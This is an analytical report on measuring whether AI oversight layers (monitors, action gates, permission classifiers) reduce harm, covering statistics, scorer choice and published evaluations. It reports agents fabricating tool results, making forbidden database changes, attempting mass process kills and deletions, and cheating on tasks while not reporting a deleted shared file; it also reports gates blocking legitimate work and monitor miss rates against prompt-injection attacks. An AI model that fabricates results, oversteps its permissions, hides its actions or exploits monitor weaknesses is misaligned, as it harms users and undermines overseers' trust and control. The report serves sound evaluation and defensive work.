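Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, breaks the expected loss from a request into three factors:

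expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × average severity of the harm.

Task success mostly reflects the first factor. An oversight layer mainly reduces the second by stopping failures before they harm anyone, so testers need failures to measure its effect. If the agent never proposes a forbidden refund during a test, the test provides no evidence about the gate meant to block it. Testers can wait for the agent to fail, or they can plant failures, as they would when testing an audit.

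### Defining the errors in advance

Researchers have to decide what counts as an error before they see the results, or they can end up counting whichever errors the layer happens to catch. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. Their definition covers unacceptable methods as well as wrong results, so an unauthorized tool call is a failure even if the customer gets the right answer. They count an abstention as a success if the agent stopped because its reasoning was incomplete or unsupported. A study can't count every abstention as a success, because a layer that withheld everything would then get a perfect score.

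Some errors are hard to define well enough to count. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people labeled 120 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. Their judgments of whether the agent had complied with the policy matched in only 65% of the conversations, and in 74% after they met to settle the criteria and labeled the conversations again. Four automatic evaluators matched the final labels in 60% to 67% of conversations, but calling every conversation compliant would have matched in 69%. A study that relied on any of these evaluators could not support a broad claim about policy compliance. A narrower error, such as cancelling a booking when the policy forbids it, is easier to score.

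### Scoring errors with a separate instrument

The scorer that identifies errors has to be independent of the oversight layer. If a monitor flags every answer that contains an unsupported number, and the scorer uses the same rule, the monitor will look perfect. The scorer also has to be accurate, because a bad one can reverse a study's conclusion.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied 13 agents that used simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The benchmark's reference text for each task only described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai". A text-matching rule accepted an answer if it shared certain words with the reference, so an agent that mentioned Mumbai could pass even if it invented the temperature.

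Gurram replaced this rule with a validator, a program that reads the record of each run. It checks whether the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, whether the resulting bookings and other changes are correct, and whether the values in the final answer match the correct tool output. Most of the simulated tools always give the same output for the same input, so the validator can recalculate the correct output. On 18 runs, the validator disagreed with the majority of three human labelers. The recalculated outputs supported the validator in 16 of these cases and the labelers in none. The labelers had worked from the same vague references as the text-matching rule.

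The choice of instrument changed the results dramatically:

| Measurement | Text matching | Three model judges | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 306 tasks | 63.4% | 29.4% | 5.6% |
| Change in failures after a planted error, in points | −3.2 | +2.5 | +22.0 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of its tasks. It wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call.

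Gurram planted an error by changing one argument in the agent's first tool call to a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. In 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the failure rate measured by the validator rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The model judges marked about two-thirds of the answers wrong even without the planted error, so they detected little change. Text matching accepted some wrong answers, because an answer about the wrong city still contained words from the reference. A company that used these judges to test an oversight layer against wrong arguments would conclude that such arguments caused almost no failures for the layer to prevent.

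Gurram also measured fabricated tool use, where an agent reports a tool's result without having run any tool. In the runs meant to contain planted errors, the rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These figures are minimums, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases a model judge flagged. They also depend on the harness. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness, but in 93.5% when it used its native tool-call format.

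Fabrication can make an agent look robust. The planted error raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's failure rate by only 0.6 points because the agent made almost no calls that Gurram could corrupt.

The validator also has a weakness, because Gurram developed its rules while looking at some of the same data. However, changing any one of 20 scoring choices moved the average success rate by at most 2.7 points, far too little to explain the differences in the table.

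### A monitor compared with random abstention

Gurram then ran agents with and without an oversight layer, a monitor with fixed rules. The monitor withheld the answer after an agent's second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o mini on 600 tasks, scored by text matching, the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% without the monitor to 32.8% with it.

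The monitor achieved this by withholding 33.5% of the answers, and withholding any large group of answers removes some wrong ones. If the operator had withheld the same number at random, the expected share of tasks with a wrong answer would have been

55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%.

About 19 of the 23 points therefore came from the number of abstentions, and about 4 from the monitor's choice of which answers to withhold. With the other four models, random abstention would have done better than the monitor. The table gives wrong answers as a share of all tasks. A model judge scored Gemini's answers, and text matching scored the rest.

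| Model | Tasks answered with monitor | Wrong, agent alone | Wrong, with monitor | Wrong, with random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.5% | 55.8% | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 39.2% | 38.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 55.3% | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.0% | 45.0% | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Hermes 3 | 86.7% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 37.3% |

Wrong answers fell most with Qwen2.5-7B, by 24 points. But only 29.9% of the answers the monitor let through were right, compared with 44.7% of the agent's answers without the monitor.

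A little algebra shows what a layer needs to do to beat random abstention. Let w be the share of the agent's answers that are wrong, m the layer's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. The layer lets through wrong answers on a share wm of all tasks. It withholds a share

q = w(1 − m) + (1 − w)f

of all answers, and withholding that many at random would let through w(1 − q) wrong ones. The layer does better if 1 − m is greater than q. Since q is a weighted average of 1 − m and f, this happens exactly when 1 − m is greater than f. In other words, the layer has to flag a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. The layer in the 1,000-task example flags 80% of wrong results and 10% of right ones. It lets through 60 wrong results, whereas random abstention at the same rate would let through 207.

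Gurram's monitor failed this test when the validator scored the answers. On the 475 tasks that the validator could score, the monitor withheld 186 answers. Without the monitor, the agent had answered 100 of those 186 tasks wrongly, fewer than the 130 expected from random abstention. The monitor withheld answers on 30% of the tasks that the agent alone got wrong and 60% of those it got right. With the monitor, the number of right answers fell from 144 to 41.

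Some of this may be chance, because the runs with and without the monitor were separate, and two identical runs of GPT-4o mini receive different verdicts on about 15% of tasks. But the result is no evidence that the monitor can pick out wrong answers. Gurram has withdrawn an earlier claim that the monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools.

Testers can reduce this noise by having a layer record its verdicts without acting on them, so that the verdict and the answer come from the same run. This works for a final filter. Testing a gate also requires separate runs with and without it, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next.

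### Risk-coverage curves

A layer's error rate means little without its coverage, the share of tasks it answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines selective risk as the average loss on the answered tasks. If every wrong answer counts equally, this is the share of delivered answers that are wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trade-off between error and coverage to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer.

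Many layers give each answer a confidence score and withhold those below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are informative, risk. A risk-coverage curve plots risk at each level of coverage. Withholding answers at random produces a horizontal line, because the remaining answers are wrong as often as before. A perfect selector would withhold the wrong answers first, so its risk would fall until none remained.

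The figures for GPT-4o mini under text matching give one point on each curve, at 66.5% coverage:

| Which answers the system withholds | Share of delivered answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 55.8% |
| Those the monitor flags | 49.3% |
| Only wrong ones | 33.5% |

The monitor achieved about 29% of the possible improvement at that coverage. To draw a curve, Gurram replayed the monitor on 442 stored runs, with a model judge scoring the answers. The rule about tool errors stayed slightly below the random line, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

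Comparing two layers at different coverage can be misleading, since one may have a lower error rate only because it answers fewer questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage, or by the area under the whole curve when they have adjustable thresholds. A smaller area means better performance on average, but an airline that must answer at least 90% of requests should compare layers at 90% coverage or above, because good performance only at lower coverage would not help it.

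### Four evaluators on the same conversations

Im compared four ways of scoring 2,160 τ²-bench conversations about airline and retail requests. The first is the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the outcome with the expected one. The second is a model judge that reads the transcript, and the third is a version of that judge that also gets the company's policy. The fourth, which Im calls a boundary evaluator, checks only whether the agent changed the database when the benchmark expected a change and left it alone otherwise.

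A judge can be very consistent and still be wrong. When the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations, and it passed 92% of those that the benchmark failed.

The 120 conversations with human labels included 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a protected booking, and 55 in which it did everything correctly. Im also tested a stronger judge on them, GPT-5.6 Sol. All the judges in this table read full transcripts:

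| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 |

If researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to test a gate, they would see almost no forbidden changes with or without the gate, so even a perfect gate would seem to have no benefit. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy, would find the forbidden changes but would also report failures in most of the correct conversations.

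The boundary evaluator's perfect score is partly a result of how Im defined a forbidden change. Im counted a change as forbidden only if the benchmark expected no change, and the evaluator checks that same fact. The evaluator also missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which humans judged the agent's decision about changing data to be wrong. In most of the conversations it missed, the agent was supposed to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

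Im also ran every task with and without a set of gates. With the gates, a model checked each proposed change, the agent could revise rejected changes, and the system stopped the conversation if revision failed. Without them, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. The gates made no significant difference to either rate. The retail test could hardly have shown a reduction, because only 2 of its 240 conversations without gates contained a forbidden change.

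The gates may have blocked legitimate work instead. With GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, the boundary evaluator scored 17 outcomes as right only without the gates and 4 as right only with them, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In one failure that Im examined, the software cut every message to 800 characters before passing it to the checking model. The order's status began at character 950, so the checker repeatedly rejected a legitimate change for lack of evidence. Reddy and colleagues tested airline gates that read the database directly, so those gates could not fail in this way.

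### Weighting errors by severity

A layer with a low miss rate can still miss the errors that matter most. Suppose an airline's agent makes 98 wrong refunds of $20 each and two of $5,000 each. Layer A catches 95 of the small ones and neither of the large ones, while layer B catches 50 of the small ones and both large ones. Layer A misses 5% of the errors and layer B misses 48%, but the errors that get past A cost $10,060 and those that get past B cost $960.

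Pan and colleagues note that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The average loss then depends on those few cases, and may change completely if a test includes one more of them. Some harms also have no sensible price, and Srivastava opposes converting harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy into money and adding them to financial losses. A study can avoid both problems by reporting the miss rate separately for each kind and severity of error, along with the false alarms and the legitimate work lost. The most severe group will usually be the smallest, and a test may contain no misses in that group.

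### The rule of three

Suppose testers have an agent propose 300 different forbidden cancellations, and the gate blocks all of them. Its miss rate could still be above zero. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n     =  0.05
n × ln(1 − p) =  ln(0.05)  ≈  −3
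p             ≈  3 / n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With 300 trials, the miss rate could be as high as about 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The rule works well for more than about 30 trials.

Testers need 29 trials without a miss to put the limit below 10%, 299 to put it below 1%, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, uses the rule to set its number of runs. A claim that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1% of runs requires a few hundred runs in each condition.

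For a miss rate, n includes only the trials in which the layer could have missed something. If 10,000 ordinary requests lead to 30 forbidden cancellation attempts and the gate blocks them all, n is 30 and the miss rate could be as high as about 10%. The airline can also use an n of 10,000 to claim that at most about 0.03% of all requests end in a forbidden cancellation, but only as long as the mix of requests stays the same.

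A test that finds no harm is weak evidence against harms too rare for the test to detect reliably. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test of 520 trials would find no harm 59% of the time if the true rate of harm were 1 in 1,000, but only 0.5% of the time if the rate were 1 in 100.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, points out that the result also depends on how carefully someone looked for harm. If the scorer detects only a share s of the harms, the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy detected 5 of Im's 11 forbidden changes. If a scorer with that detection rate found no harm in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.2%, before allowing for uncertainty in the detection rate.

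### Repeated trials of one scenario

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but agent tests often repeat a few scenarios many times. Suppose the airline writes 20 scenarios and runs each one 50 times, for 1,000 trials. If the gate blocks the forbidden action in either every run of a scenario or none of them, the repeats add no information, so n should be 20.

Usually the repeats add some information. The formula for the effective number of judges on a panel applies here too. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario (the intraclass correlation) and each scenario has m runs, the effective number of trials is roughly

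n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If ρ is 0.5, the airline's 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 39 independent ones, and the limit on the miss rate is nearly 8% instead of 0.3%. Running each scenario 500 times would raise the effective number only to 40. Writing more scenarios would help much more. Kaur cautions that the formula is approximate and recommends using a statistical model of the clustering to calculate the final limit.

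Correlations of this size are common. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found values from 0.30 to 0.77 when agents repeated tasks from the GAIA benchmark. They also calculated that 400 runs could give a much more precise average with 100 tasks run four times each than with ten tasks run 40 times each. Repeated verdicts from a model judge are also correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item were worth only one to two independent ratings.

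*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly n can shrink. It measured a verifier's false alarm rate by checking whether a test suite would reject good code when run without internet access. The offline tests rejected none of 281 patches (proposed code changes) that the original tests had accepted.

| What counts as one trial | n | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
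| Any patch | 281 | 1.1% |
| A patch whose test setup changed offline | 59 | 5.0% |
| A task with at least one such patch | 25 | 11.3% |

The two setups were identical for the other 222 patches, so those patches could not reveal a difference. Patches for the same task may also succeed or fail together, so counting tasks may be safer, but the resulting limit applies to the share of tasks affected, not the share of patches. Ding and colleagues observed no false alarms but conclude that their result "gives no safety assurance".

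### New cases and changed agents

Builders can unintentionally fit a layer to the cases they test it on, as may have happened with Reddy and colleagues' airline gates. A fairer test would use cases the builders never saw. The airline could ask people who had no part in writing the gates to draw requests from a later month and add difficult ones. It should report results for the two groups separately, because adding difficult cases changes how common errors are, which changes the layer's precision.

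Unseen cases also have to resemble the layer's real work. Kaur points out that finding no harm in a test does not show that harm in actual use is limited, unless there is reason to think the test resembles that use. To keep developers from fitting their systems to public tests, Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access.

A sound result can become outdated. Pan and colleagues call for retesting anything that a change to the model, prompt, policy, tools or workflow may have affected. Srivastava proposes attaching each result to the exact version of the system tested, with an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. If the airline changed its refund tool, it would repeat the refund tests but could keep results about seat changes that didn't depend on that tool. This could save a lot of testing, but nobody has yet shown that the method leads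 to better decisions.

In Gurram's study, a small change to the harness made the monitor perform worse than random abstention. The original prompt didn't tell agents which arguments each tool accepted, so their calls often caused errors. Under text matching with GPT-4o mini, the monitor's rule about tool errors was right in 85% of its abstentions, while its rule about unsupported numbers was right in only 24%, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures. When Gurram added the missing argument descriptions to the prompt, the agent's success rate rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Most of the malformed calls disappeared, so the rule about tool errors applied to only 2.7% of runs.

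## How much is owed to the layer and how much to the model

Improving an agent, as Gurram did with a better prompt, can leave its oversight layer with little to catch. Companies often change both at once, for example by installing a new model and a new gate in the same month. If the number of wrong results then falls by 87%, the drop alone doesn't show which change to credit.

### The two-by-two design

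Testers can separate the effects of the layer and the model by running the same tasks on a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without the layer. The example of 1,000 tasks already gives all four results if the layer is a final filter with the same error rates on both models.

| Wrong results delivered | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 300 | 60 |
| Stronger model | 194 | 39 |

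The new model and the layer together prevent 261 wrong results. If the company adds the layer first, the layer prevents 240 of them and the new model another 21, so the layer's share of the credit seems to be 92%. If the new model comes first, it prevents 106 and the layer 155, and the layer's share drops to 59%. Both splits are correct, because either change alone would have prevented many of the same errors, and no experiment can assign those errors to just one of the changes. A study should therefore report all four numbers instead of a single share.

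The model and the layer interact if the layer's effect depends on which model it checks. The answer can differ between counts and proportions. The layer prevents 240 errors with the weaker model and 155 with the stronger one, an interaction of 85 errors. But it stops 80% of the errors in both cases, so there is no interaction in proportions. A company needs the counts to decide whether the layer is still worth its price after a model upgrade, and the proportions to see whether the layer has become worse at recognizing errors. Stronger models' errors are often harder to detect. If the layer stopped only 40% of the stronger model's errors, it would prevent 78 instead of 155, and there would be an interaction by both measures.

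An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate includes chance variation from all four versions. To estimate it as precisely as the layer's effect on one model, testers need about twice as many runs of each version.

### A prompt-injection test of two developers' agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a test that resembles this design. Auto mode is the classifier-based gate that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file the agent will read. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or a fraudulent payment.

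| Share of attacks that succeeded | Without a review layer | With a review layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 137 and 42 successes in 720 attempts. The reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the ten runs of each scenario are counted as one trial (p is roughly 0.01). For the Claude models, 0.09% corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Even if a layer had no effect, there would be a one-in-four chance that both successes came in the runs without it. The test's best evidence that a review layer works therefore concerns OpenAI's Auto-review, not auto mode.

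The choice of model seems to matter more than the layer here, since the Claude models without a layer resisted more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol with one. But each row of the table has its own harness and its own layer, and nobody ran GPT-5.6 Sol under auto mode or a Claude model under Auto-review. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser tools, but other parts of the harnesses could account for some of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at "high".

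The attacks may also have favored one side, because they were optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. This would make the test harder for newer Claude models if they inherited its weaknesses, and easier if Anthropic had since trained those weaknesses away. Nobody tuned the attacks to get past either review layer, though a determined attacker would. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published the results.

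A cleaner test would run an old and a new Claude model in the same version of Claude Code, with auto mode on and off, using attacks tuned against neither model. The old model must be one that attackers often fool, because otherwise the layer would again have nothing to stop.

By the rule of three, no successes in 720 independent attempts would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4%. Ten runs of one scenario are not independent, however:

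| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Effective number of trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | about 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | about 4% |

Testing three Claude models adds less evidence than it seems to, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios. In the worst case, the true rate with auto mode could be about 4%, not far below the 5.83% that Trajectory Labs measured for Auto-review.

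These rates are also per attack, not per session. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, while only 36 distinguished levels of severity. They warn against treating such rates as probabilities of harm in deployment, and suggest multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by how often the situation arises. If one session in 10,000 contained an attack like these, a 5.83% success rate would mean about six successful attacks per million sessions. An airline agent that reads email from strangers might face attacks far more often.

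### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic published four other results for auto mode, and they support different kinds of claim.

| Result | Kind of claim | Was the agent's work the same on both sides? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, the classifier 89% | Oversight | Yes |
| The classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% | Oversight | Yes |
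| Of flagged sessions, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode contained serious unrequested harm | Oversight | No |
| Adopters of auto mode produced 25% more pull requests | Productivity | No |

For the study of human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked with Claude Code in a prepared environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands.

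Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. That leaves 137 commands that both blocked and 110 that neither blocked. If these testers had also reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the combination would have caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% of all the commands.

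In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. The high rate isn't proof of carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The testers approved 86% of the planted dangerous commands, which is better evidence. They also became less attentive with repetition, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same.

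People examine some requests more closely than others. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. An airline might therefore get better oversight by asking staff to approve a few large refunds than by asking them to approve every step of every conversation.

This is good evidence for a narrow oversight claim. The classifier's 116 misses give a miss rate of 11%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 13% if the trials are independent. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so the true interval could be much wider. It reports no false alarm rate from this study for either the testers or the classifier. The commands were obviously dangerous, and auto mode missed 17% of the subtler real cases from March. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better.

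For some users, auto mode replaces partial manual approval or no checks at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. For a session with no checks, the relevant comparison is between 89% and zero.

### A retest, flagged sessions and pull requests

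Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that the classifier missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

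The attacks were in recorded sessions, so the agent's behavior was the same in both tests and the whole improvement came from the layer. Few studies of layers can separate the two. But the fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both sets of attacks, including the ones Anthropic had seen, so it may slightly overstate the improvement. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the retest, so the new version may simply block more of everything. It cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

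The comparison of real sessions is much weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (7 or above, such as deleting rows from a production database) was more than twice as common in flagged sessions with manual approval, and the gap held at every level of severity.

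Users were not randomly assigned to auto mode or manual approval, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each action himself. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more production-level harm than auto mode sessions, even if auto mode prevents none.

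Another problem is that the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic hasn't published how often sessions in each mode are flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions are longer. Serious harm would then occur in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and at least 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and the comparison would favor manual approval. The published result is therefore compatible with auto mode having a large benefit or no benefit.

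The 25% increase in pull requests is not evidence about oversight, and it doesn't show greater capability either, since a team can produce more pull requests by making each one smaller. Teams that adopt a new feature early may already have been the most active users. Auto mode could well make people more productive by interrupting them less, but this comparison can't separate that effect from differences in who chose to adopt it.

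Anthropic's own rollout allowed a better test. From August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Comparing the changes in pull requests and serious incidents between the two groups, regardless of which mode each user chose, would remove much of the self-selection bias.

### The argument that better models make layers unnecessary

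In the prompt-injection test, Claude models without a review layer did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with one. A company might conclude that it should buy the best model and do without the layer. As a general argument, this needs four premises:

1. As models improve, they make fewer of the errors that the layer catches.
2. Eventually, the errors that the layer would catch cost less than the layer itself.
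3. The operator can tell when this has happened.
4. The operator doesn't respond by giving the agent more dangerous work.

How rare errors have to become depends on what they cost. Let e be the share of actions that are wrong, m the layer's miss rate, f its false alarm rate, H the average harm of an error, a the cost of a false alarm and k the cost of a check. The layer is worth running if

e(1 − m)H > k + (1 − e)fa.

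Suppose a check costs one cent, a false alarm takes $2 of staff time, the false alarm rate is 5% and the miss rate is 20%. The layer then costs about 11 cents per action. If a wrong refund costs the airline $500, the layer saves money if the agent makes more than about one such error in 3,600 actions. Good models might well become more accurate than that, and the airline could then reasonably remove the layer.

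If an error costs $1 million, the threshold is about one in 7 million. Strong models do make large-scale errors. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that was trying to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

The operator would also struggle to confirm that such errors had become rare enough. By the rule of three, showing that the refund agent makes fewer than one error in 3,600 actions takes about 11,000 trials without an error, and the equivalent test for the million-dollar errors takes about 22 million. So for the most harmful errors, the third premise fails even if the first two are true. A model might be good enough to run without the layer, but nobody could establish this by testing.

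The comparison also changes if the layer becomes cheaper. In August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its individual and Team plans for the classifier's extra computation. A layer built on a language model may also raise fewer false alarms as models improve, so progress in models can lower both sides of the inequality.

### Whether errors fall as capability rises

The evidence on the first premise is mixed. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics and medicine. As each model's capability score, they used the weighted combination of these scores that varied most across the models, which accounted for 71% of the variance. They then measured how closely the models' capability ranking matched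 their ranking on each safety benchmark, with a higher safety score always meaning safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error | States confidence that matches its accuracy | 20% |
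| MACHIAVELLI | Causes little harm in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlated with capability at least as strongly as ordinary capability tests did. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as progress in safety.

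Some of these scores would have improved without any special effort, as the redundancy argument predicts. But the scores that tracked capability most closely largely measure knowledge, and an agent can know the fare rules and still fail to apply them. On two of the behavioral tests, more capable models scored worse. These were chat models from 2024 or earlier, and most of the tests used short-answer questions, so the correlations may not hold for current agents. The problem Ren and colleagues identified still applies to anyone who sells a layer together with a new model. If the vendor reports only that policy violations fell, buyers can mistake the model's improvement for the layer's.

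Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA's research tasks. They measured consistency between runs and robustness to tool failures, changed data formats and reworded requests. They also measured how well an agent's stated confidence predicted its success, and how often and how seriously it broke rules. Over two years of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

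The results behind the average differ widely. The redundancy argument is strongest for violations, because the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. Consistency hardly improved, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Agents became better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model, and a program can often catch them by recalculating the amount.

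Part of the lag comes from the way Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. An agent that goes from always failing a task to succeeding half the time makes fewer errors, but its consistency score drops from 1 to 0. Their predictability measure works in the opposite direction. It uses the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and the result. For an agent that always states its average success rate, this difference averages 0.25 when it is right half the time and 0.09 when it is right 90% of the time, although it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. Reliability therefore lagged even though a third of the overall score should rise with accuracy almost automatically.

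The study used only one harness for each benchmark, and a language model judged the violations, so its exact figures could change with another harness or judge. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly reliable, but they say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that developers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

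### Differences in how often agents cheat

Cheating is another error that a better model might stop making. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared folder, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives further rates.

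| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

When models differ this much, the choice of model can matter more than a fairly good layer. If a layer stopped 80% of the cheating by any model, Gemini 3.8 Flash with the layer would still cheat in about 12.6% of runs, more than 15 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra without it. The layer would prevent cheating in about 50 of every 100 runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash and in fewer than one of every 100 by GPT-6.2 Astra.

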